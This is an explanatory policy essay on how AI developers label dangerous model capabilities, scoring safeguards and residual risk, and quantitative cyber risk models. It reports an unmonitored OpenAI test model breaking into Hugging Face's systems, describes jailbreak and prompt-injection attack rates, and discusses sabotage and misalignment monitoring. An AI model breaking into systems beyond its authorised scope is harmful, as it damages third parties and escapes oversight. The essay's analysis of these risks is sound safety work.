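One response to this uncertainty is to add more levels. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a proposal from June 2026, notes that Anthropic already makes decisions in the grey area between CB-1 and CB-2 and argues for a series of warning levels there. Anthropic would fix the trigger for each level before seeing the results, which would leave less room for motivated reasoning and help outsiders follow its decisions. Because the triggers would respond to partial evidence, any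 bias would be towards caution.

The proposal avoids part of the measurement problem. If a trigger is a particular test result, testers only need to check whether the model achieved it, without first inferring its true ability. They would still have to show that the result is meaningful, and a model that saturated the tests could set off all the warnings at once. Each warning would also need its own consequence, or it would be dropped as Low and Medium were. Some consequences could come from the steps that Anthropic now associates with novel weapons. For example, the first warning might widen the range of requests that Anthropic's filters block, and a later one might require security near RAND's level 4.

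## Marking a designation as precautionary or confirmed

A developer that rates a model High may have shown that the model has the dangerous ability, or may only have failed to rule it out. GPT-6 Astra has one rating of each kind. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity after watching it break into well-defended software. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI concluded in the system card that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Yet the card's overview of the ratings states that Astra reaches both levels, without marking either as precautionary.

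Marking each designation as precautionary or confirmed would show readers how sure the developer is about a model's capability. Sub-levels within High would not, because they would show only how capable the developer thinks the model is.

Developers' policies differ on what to do when it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. Under the policy that Anthropic followed in 2025, a model needed stronger safeguards if it reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that it was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework has no option for "we cannot rule it out", although OpenAI has repeatedly published that finding.

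### When doubt is reason enough

A developer can make two mistakes. It can miss a dangerous model, or it can designate a harmless one and impose refusals, monitoring and delays for nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *C*_miss the cost of a miss and *C*_false the cost of a needless designation. Without a designation, the expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. With one, it is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Designating is better when

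*p* × *C*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, or *p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless designation, the developer should act when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should act only when *p* is above 50 percent. The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If they prevent only half, the 1/21 cut-off rises to 1/11, or about 9 percent.

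The harm from each kind of error also depends on the designation's level and timing. A needless Critical designation does more harm because it can stop training. If it does five times as much harm as in the first example and the harm from a miss is unchanged, the cut-off is 5/25, or 20 percent. Once a developer has built a set of safeguards, applying them to the next model takes little extra work. If the harm from a needless designation falls to a fifth of that in the first example, the cut-off drops to about 1 percent. A developer could therefore be right to designate one model at 5 percent and to keep the designation for its successor at 2 percent.

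Developers do sometimes underestimate a model's capabilities. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. In July, before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the company might already have passed its own red lines.

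A developer that follows the rule will also raise many false alarms. If it designates ten models that each have a 10 percent chance of having the ability, about nine will lack it. That can be the right policy, but anyone who assumes all ten designations reflect demonstrated dangers will be badly misinformed, and may take less notice when a developer does demonstrate a danger. Developers don't publish *p* with their designations, and numerical risk models are still too rough to estimate it reliably, so "cannot rule out" might mean a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent chance.

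### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had deployed a model under that standard. It had decided that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected that near-future models might. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it had ruled out the need for anything stronger.

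Anthropic's practical reason for acting early was that it could develop and refine the protections before it depended on them. This makes an unnecessary designation less wasteful, because the developer still gains practice with the protections. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. In the announcement, it did not give a date for reaching that conclusion or say what results would support it.

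A commenter on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and whether the difference meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The second question is a fair one about any if-then commitment, because a promise that takes effect when a model "reaches" a level may or may not apply to a precautionary designation.

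In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models had already been close to High, and that the improvements since then, though each looked minor by itself, could together take a model over the threshold without any single test showing a jump.

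The test results were mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models.
- On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but still fell short of the median expert's 42 percent.
- SecureBio gave it ten questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
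- Seven outside experts thought it could help people with laboratory experience a great deal. They also thought that novices would still need practical skills, and that the model's errors could set back a semi-experienced person by months.

It is hard to tell from these results whether the agent had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI didn't claim to know. But the shorter descriptions of OpenAI's decision left out this doubt. The commentary *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes both the company's statement that it had no definitive evidence and a post by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who called the agent the first model the company had "classified as 'High'" for biological risk. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only Barak's post would probably assume OpenAI had shown that the agent had crossed the threshold.

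OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model, used almost the same wording about biology. In February 2026 the company extended the approach to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a coding model as High in that domain because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

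### How Astra went from possible to confirmed

Astra's designation is the clearest case of a change from precautionary to confirmed. OpenAI announced the precautionary designation on 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and confirmed it 25 days later, on 1 September.

The benchmark scores alone might not have justified the change. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody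 had reported.

The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and then supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into full control of a hardened operating system. In both trials, Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened target without human help.

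Even this confirmation required some judgement. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but its own expert trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. So "confirmed" here means that OpenAI had direct evidence and judged it sufficient, which is much stronger than "cannot rule out" but still short of certainty.

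Most of the disruption happened while the finding was still precautionary. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra had no part. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of the Astra jobs it had paused still did not meet its stricter security controls, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the designation.

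OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards separately before releasing the model. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to get access later through the company's programme for security professionals. For everyone else, monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, sometimes on tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI admitted that this was more friction than it ultimately wanted.

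OpenAI's rules were also unclear about the precautionary stage. If the August finding counted as reaching Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt development from 7 August until it had specified adequate safeguards. If it did not, OpenAI was acting voluntarily. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it doesn't specify whether development must halt. OpenAI continued the work that met its new controls, and outsiders could not tell which rule it was following. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before it had done so.

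### What a fuller label would say

The simplest proposal is to publish the finding with the level, as in "High (precautionary)" or "Critical (confirmed)". This would add one word to the label and require no new tests, since system cards usually contain the information already. It would also make the distinction less likely to be lost in news coverage. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) used the words "cannot rule out" in its first sentence. Twelve days later, while OpenAI was still saying that Astra "may" meet the threshold, eWeek's headline referred to models that "reach" it.

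A precautionary designation could also have a review date, by which the developer would have to confirm, lift or renew it and publish its reasons. The date would have to allow enough time to gather the evidence. OpenAI settled its question about Astra in under four weeks because it could test the model directly on software, but a trial of whether novices can do laboratory work takes much longer.

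The developer could also state beforehand which results would confirm the designation and which would lift it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and the developer plans a laboratory trial that would come out positive for 90 percent of models with the ability and 20 percent of those without it. A positive result would raise the probability to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33 percent. A negative result would lower it to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4 percent. That is below the 4.8 percent in the first example, so the developer could lift the designation.

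The positive result would not confirm the ability, since the model would still be twice as likely to lack it as to have it. If models passed equally often with and without the ability, the developer would learn nothing from the trial. OpenAI's current evidence on biology has this problem. OpenAI thinks two of the three High tests that Astra passed may be saturated. It says evidence from laboratory trials might change its mind, but it doesn't give a date or say what result would do so.

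Labels could also record doubt about models placed below a threshold. When OpenAI placed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Critical for cybersecurity, its Safety Advisory Group found that it had sufficient evidence to do so. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in at most 5.5 percent of attempts on the test of recent browser flaws, far behind Astra. Anthropic was much less sure when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating entry-level research. A label that said only "below the threshold" would not show this difference.

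### No designation lifted so far

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have lifted a precautionary designation.

| First precautionary designation | Date | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons, ASL-3 | May 2025 | Anthropic later judged that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons |
| ChatGPT agent, biology and chemistry, High | July 2025 | OpenAI still described the High rating as precautionary for Astra in September 2026 |
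| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, High | February 2026 | OpenAI extended the safeguards to later models, and Astra passed the next threshold |
| Astra, cybersecurity, Critical | August 2026 | OpenAI confirmed the designation in September |

This record doesn't show that the original designations were right. A later model clearly having an ability is weak evidence that an earlier one did. The companies may have designated only models that were very likely to be dangerous, which would make false alarms rare. But they had little reason to go back and check. By the time a long trial produces a result, the developer may have released a stronger model, and the existing safeguards are easy to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month after GPT-5.3-Codex came out, describes the first general-purpose model to get the High cybersecurity safeguards.

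Developers can also make a false alarm less disruptive without revisiting the level, as Anthropic did when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. This helps users but weakens the incentive to find out whether a precautionary designation is correct. A review date would matter most in such cases, because a provisional label can otherwise last for years without anyone deciding to keep it.

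### Does a weaker word mean weaker safeguards?

One objection to adding "precautionary" is that it makes the safeguards sound optional. Customers who lose access to useful answers could cite the word when they ask for exceptions, and managers could treat the safeguards as the first thing to cut when a release is late. A designation of "High" alone would give both groups less justification.

The usual reply is that two models can have identical safeguards while the developer reports different evidence for each. OpenAI, for example, required its strictest security controls for work on Astra while still saying only that the model might be Critical. It also turned on safeguards for ChatGPT agent, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for assigning High before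 it had definitive evidence.

Two other cases are less reassuring. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the ChatGPT agent system card, complained that OpenAI had not said whether it had put the security controls required at High in place, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued that its framework required the safeguards only if high cyber capability was combined with the ability to act alone over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

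In that dispute, OpenAI based its defence on a condition about autonomy and did not argue that a precautionary High designation required less than a confirmed one. The ambiguity was in the rules for High itself, so a label alone would not have resolved it.

The objection still partly holds where a framework doesn't tie safeguards to precautionary designations. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company will "start to work on safeguards", which is weaker than a promise to have them ready before release. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter because doubt alone could trigger the full requirements. OpenAI could match that policy by promising to apply every safeguard required for a confirmed designation to a precautionary one, until it publishes its reasons for lifting the precautionary designation.

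## Scoring capability, safeguards and residual risk separately

Even a confirmed designation describes only what a model can do. OpenAI released Astra with a Critical designation, which would have been just as accurate if Astra had no safeguards.

A two-part designation would separately score the model's capability and how well its safeguards hold, then state the residual risk.

### One model released in two ways

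A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them and offer the model only through an interface the developer controls. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that their systems are safe enough, gives both as examples of deployment. The choice greatly changes the safeguards but not what the model can do.

Suppose a model called Cedar is rated High for biology. Each year 100 people make a serious attempt to misuse it, and anyone who gets its full help has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. When people use Cedar through its interface, it refuses 80 percent of the attempts, filters stop 90 percent of the rest, and staff who monitor accounts stop half of what remains. The share that gets through is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

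With open weights, people run Cedar on their own computers, where the developer has no filters or monitoring and can't ensure that the model's refusals stay in place. The example therefore assumes that safeguards block no attempts.

| | Monitored interface | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | High | High |
| Share of attempts that get through | 1 percent | 100 percent |
| Expected disasters a year | 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 | 100 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.1 |
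| Average interval | 1,000 years | 10 years |

Both versions would get the same capability label, although one is 100 times as dangerous. The developer could also fix a weak filter later but could not recall published weights.

The 1 percent figure is probably optimistic because it depends on the layers failing independently. Someone skilled enough to get past the refusals is also more likely than most to get past the filters.

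The first version of Cedar becomes the second if someone steals its weights and publishes them. If there is a 2 percent chance of this happening at the start of the year, the expected number of disasters becomes 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.003. Two thirds of that comes from stolen weights, so perfect filters would remove only a third of the risk. A safeguard score therefore needs separate entries for misuse and for weight security.

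### From two columns to Risk Reports

OpenAI's 2023 framework came close to a two-part designation by scoring models before and after safeguards. According to *openai preparedness framework*, a forum summary of the policy, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests at least every time effective compute doubled. It would first train the model further to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

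The score before safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI had to secure the model, and the score after safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release it or develop it further. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate limits for release and for further training. He also warned that no group of testers can draw out every capability that internet users will after release, so thresholds have to allow for more than the testers can demonstrate.

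The framework did not score safeguards directly. Readers had to infer their strength from the gap between the columns, which was a rough guide because there were only four levels. Safeguards that stopped 90% of attempts and safeguards that stopped 99.9% might both have moved a model from High to Medium. OpenAI's current framework has no second column.

From October 2024, Anthropic used a Capability Report to present the evidence on what a model could do, and a separate Safeguards Report to assess whether the protections met the required standard. It wanted to give its decision makers a fuller picture and make it easier to get feedback, and it added internal critics and outside experts to the process. The reports could also include weaknesses in the evidence. For example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a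 model, which it had noted in its internal Capability Report.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, which cover capability and safeguards together and draw a conclusion about residual risk. Its policy requires a new report every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must assess the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat after mitigations, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

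The word "absolute" prevents a developer from describing a dangerous model as low-risk on the grounds that competitors already offer the same help. Anthropic may still make that argument, but if it plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust helps oversee Anthropic and has no financial stake in it.

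### How Anthropic worded its first conclusions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February assessed four threats, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. The summary can be condensed as follows:

| Threat | Capability and behaviour | Main mitigations | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the model | Staff use it heavily, but Anthropic does not believe it has dangerous, coherent goals | Monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | "Very low but not negligible" |
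| Automated research | Handles long software tasks but is far from fully automating research | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | High levels of relevant knowledge | Filters, vetting of exempt users, searches for jailbreaks, weight security | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not yet able to help well-resourced teams | Monitoring of capability | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

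The ratings are similar for very different reasons. Anthropic rated automated research "very low" because the model wasn't capable enough, so a failure of safeguards would hardly have mattered. For known weapons, the model had much of the relevant knowledge, so the rating depended on filters and other safeguards. A reader who saw only the last column wouldn't know which ratings to revise after news of a jailbreak.

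Novel weapons got the worst rating even though Anthropic judged that the model couldn't yet give the relevant help. Anthropic called this threat inherently uncertain, and the harm could far exceed that of COVID-19. Anthropic writes on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the summary's ratings are words, so readers can't check whether "very low" means the same probability for research as for weapons.

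Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. The decision was cautious, but it used one word for both the size of the risk and Anthropic's doubt about it. A separate statement of confidence would have made the change easier to interpret.

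### What could go into a safeguard score

The simplest component of a safeguards score is the share of jailbreak attempts that a model refuses. In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

A refusal rate that sounds high can offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer from Astra, and a chance above 99 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures and a monitoring system may flag repeated attempts.

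Some tests account for repeated attempts. In OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' defences, measured repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in outside content to redirect an AI agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

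Part of Astra's lead may come from the choice of test prompts. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat GPT models, so it expected earlier models to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It ran these tests without its production filters, so they measure only one layer of protection and probably understate what the whole system stops.

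Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. A model that would fail 1 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. The tests also may not resemble what attackers will do. Astra never attacked a forbidden target in one test, but OpenAI similarly says this doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

Red-team effort, meaning the time or money that skilled testers need to defeat the safeguards, is closer to what a real attacker faces. In October 2026, Anthropic reported comparing an automated red-teaming system it had built with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Both used the same eight questions against three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. An automated attacker makes it easier to repeat a measurement and see whether new filters are better than old ones. But the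 result depends on the attacker's skill, so a filter that takes testers 40 hours to defeat this year might take more skilled testers four hours next year.

RAND's five levels are a ready-made score for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that the security should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states, so the scale can stay the same when particular controls change. The scale covers only theft, so a model with excellent weight security can still have weak filters, and it doesn't apply to a model whose weights are public. The highest levels are hard to test because a developer can't easily arrange a realistic attack by a major state.

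When OpenAI confirmed Astra's designation, it said it was working with industry partners on a shared jailbreak rating system. If companies rated jailbreaks on the same scale, outsiders could compare their severity across companies. But the ratings would cover only jailbreaks that somebody had found, so a developer that searched less thoroughly might appear to have a better record unless it also had to publish how thoroughly it had searched.

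Most of these measures concern people who misuse or steal a model. They barely address harm from a model that acts against its instructions without a malicious user, a threat for which the model's tendencies matter as much as its safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe, pervasive misalignment undetected by its tests was "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. Anthropic's low risk rating therefore depended heavily on the model being well behaved, and a designation for this threat would need a separate score for behaviour.

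### When safeguards excuse the capability

The main objection to the two-part designation is that a good enough safeguard score can offset any level of capability. If Cedar became ten times as dangerous, its developer could report the same residual risk by claiming that 0.1 percent of attempts got through instead of 1 percent. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which figure was correct, and a company that wanted to release the model would have a strong reason to believe the lower one.

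A safeguard score is easier to overstate than a capability score because safeguards have to work everywhere people can reach the model. Suppose 5 percent of attempts to misuse Cedar come through a route the developer forgot to protect. About 6 percent of all attempts then get through (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1), even though every test of the main interface still gives 1 percent.

Anthropic had such a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when its biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and talked to its models. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts afterwards.

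The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but thought the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed. It acknowledged that its February report had not considered these platforms, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Better jailbreak tests would not have prevented the mistake, because the filters could have scored perfectly on them while switched off for the contractors.

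Developers could limit the damage from errors in estimating residual risk by basing some requirements on the capability score alone. OpenAI's 2023 framework did this for security, where requirements depended on the score before safeguards. A developer could extend the idea by setting minimum protections for each capability level, however low its estimate of residual risk. It could also list every route to the model that its safeguard score covers, including internal tools and contractors' platforms. The minimums would sometimes require more protection than the residual risk justifies, but protection would no longer depend entirely on estimating that risk correctly.

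### What outside reviewers can check

The usual reply to the objection is that someone other than the developer should check the score. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though The Next Web noted in August that the Trust had not done so. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who do the work can have a financial interest in Anthropic.

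Anthropic has brought in reviewers before its policy required them. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find weak arguments but would struggle to discover an unprotected platform that the developer had left out.

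Wider access might help with that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. It had also tried a quicker check for the August report by giving its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asking it to review the draft. According to The Next Web, the model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. The exercise was useful but hardly independent, because the model was reviewing an assessment of its own risks.

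METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on METR's greater access. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. A single label would make this look like either agreement or disagreement, whereas with separate scores METR could dispute the capability score and still accept the conclusion about residual risk.

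Readers can't check most of the reasons behind the conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR. METR explained that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redactions relevant to those conclusions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

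## Estimating the probability of harm step by step

One reader might take Anthropic's "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. A numerical risk estimate avoids this ambiguity. It can also rise or fall by any amount, so a model's rating doesn't have to jump from one category to the next.

Suppose that criminals attempt 20 major cyberattacks a year and that each success costs $500 million. Without AI, 2 percent of the attacks succeed. With a certain model's help, 5 percent do. The expected yearly loss is then:

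- No AI help: 20 × 0.02 × $500 million = $200 million.
- AI help in every attack: 20 × 0.05 × $500 million = $500 million.
- Safeguards that block the help in 80 percent of attacks: (16 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.05) × $500 million = $260 million.

The model adds $300 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $60 million with them. The developer can also calculate the benefit of better safeguards. Blocking the model's help in 90 percent of attacks, for example, would prevent another $30 million in expected harm a year. Estimating the inputs (the 20, the 2 percent and the 5 percent) is harder than doing the arithmetic.

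### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for estimating such numbers. The team works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team then applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack with outside security experts.

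The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities in cybersecurity alone, so the team dropped unrealistic combinations and favoured attacks that were already common or that AI seemed likely to help. The nine remaining scenarios range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The second step breaks each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team splits the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, because an expert can judge how often an intruder gains administrator rights more easily than how often a whole attack succeeds. Splitting too finely causes other errors, because the model covers only particular attack routes and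 misses others. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate different pieces.

The third step estimates the risk without AI, mostly from incident records, surveys and reports by security companies. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. These are some of the team's estimates:

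| Stage of the attack | Chance of success, if the earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60 percent |
| Running malicious code | 50 percent |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70 percent |
| Spreading to other machines | 65 percent |
| Collecting data | 90 percent |
| Keeping remote control | 90 percent |
| Encrypting the systems | 80 percent |

Each stage has at least a 50 percent chance of success, but the chance of completing all seven is only 8.8 percent, and the remaining stages lower it to 6.4 percent. The team assumes ten such gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

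An outside expert reviewed each of these baselines. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

In the fourth step, the team chose measurements of AI ability that might predict changes in each factor. It used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is built on 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding flaws. Some of the matches are weak. For example, the team tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because that benchmark includes cryptography, but admitted that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

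In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the factors. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to get into the network if it had full access to an AI that can reliably do a given task but nothing harder. For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again. Once they have done this for about five levels of task difficulty, anyone can use a new model's benchmark results to get an estimate without consulting the experts again.

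This takes a lot of work. Each expert had to answer 50 such questions for the ransomware scenario alone. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, it used simulated experts, prompting the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender.

The last step combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because each draw uses only one expert's values, an expert's pessimism about every factor carries through the whole calculation. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

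Suppose that in the $500 million example, the 90 percent range for each of the three inputs runs from half the stated value to double it. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90 percent range for the loss is about $150 million to $1.7 billion (assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). If the errors all go the same way, the range is $62.5 million to $4 billion.

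### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate rose most for email fraud by amateurs, because AI could already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could do every task on both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI added risk mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others by improving attacks or increasing the damage.

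In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead or slow skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how the simulated experts described their uncertainty.

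For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the rows, but the top of the first range is about 200 times its bottom, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference.

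The first row is out of date. In October 2025, the best models the team considered solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. GPT-6 Astra has since broken into a hardened browser without ideas from humans, so the second row probably better reflects what attackers could do with today's strongest models.

Both rows may be too low. The nine human experts, who estimated the same ransomware scenario, expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The human and simulated experts nearly agreed on the chance of success at each stage, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. The human answers had problems too. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a value a third as large, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The team advises against using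 the exact figures for decisions, though it thinks they can help rank risks.

The study also leaves out safeguards, assuming that attackers have full use of the model on the grounds that determined people can still jailbreak even leading systems. To estimate residual risk, a developer would have to add a factor for how often attackers get the model's help, like the 80 percent in the earlier example. The study doesn't model improvements in defence either, so its estimates could be too high for companies that respond quickly.

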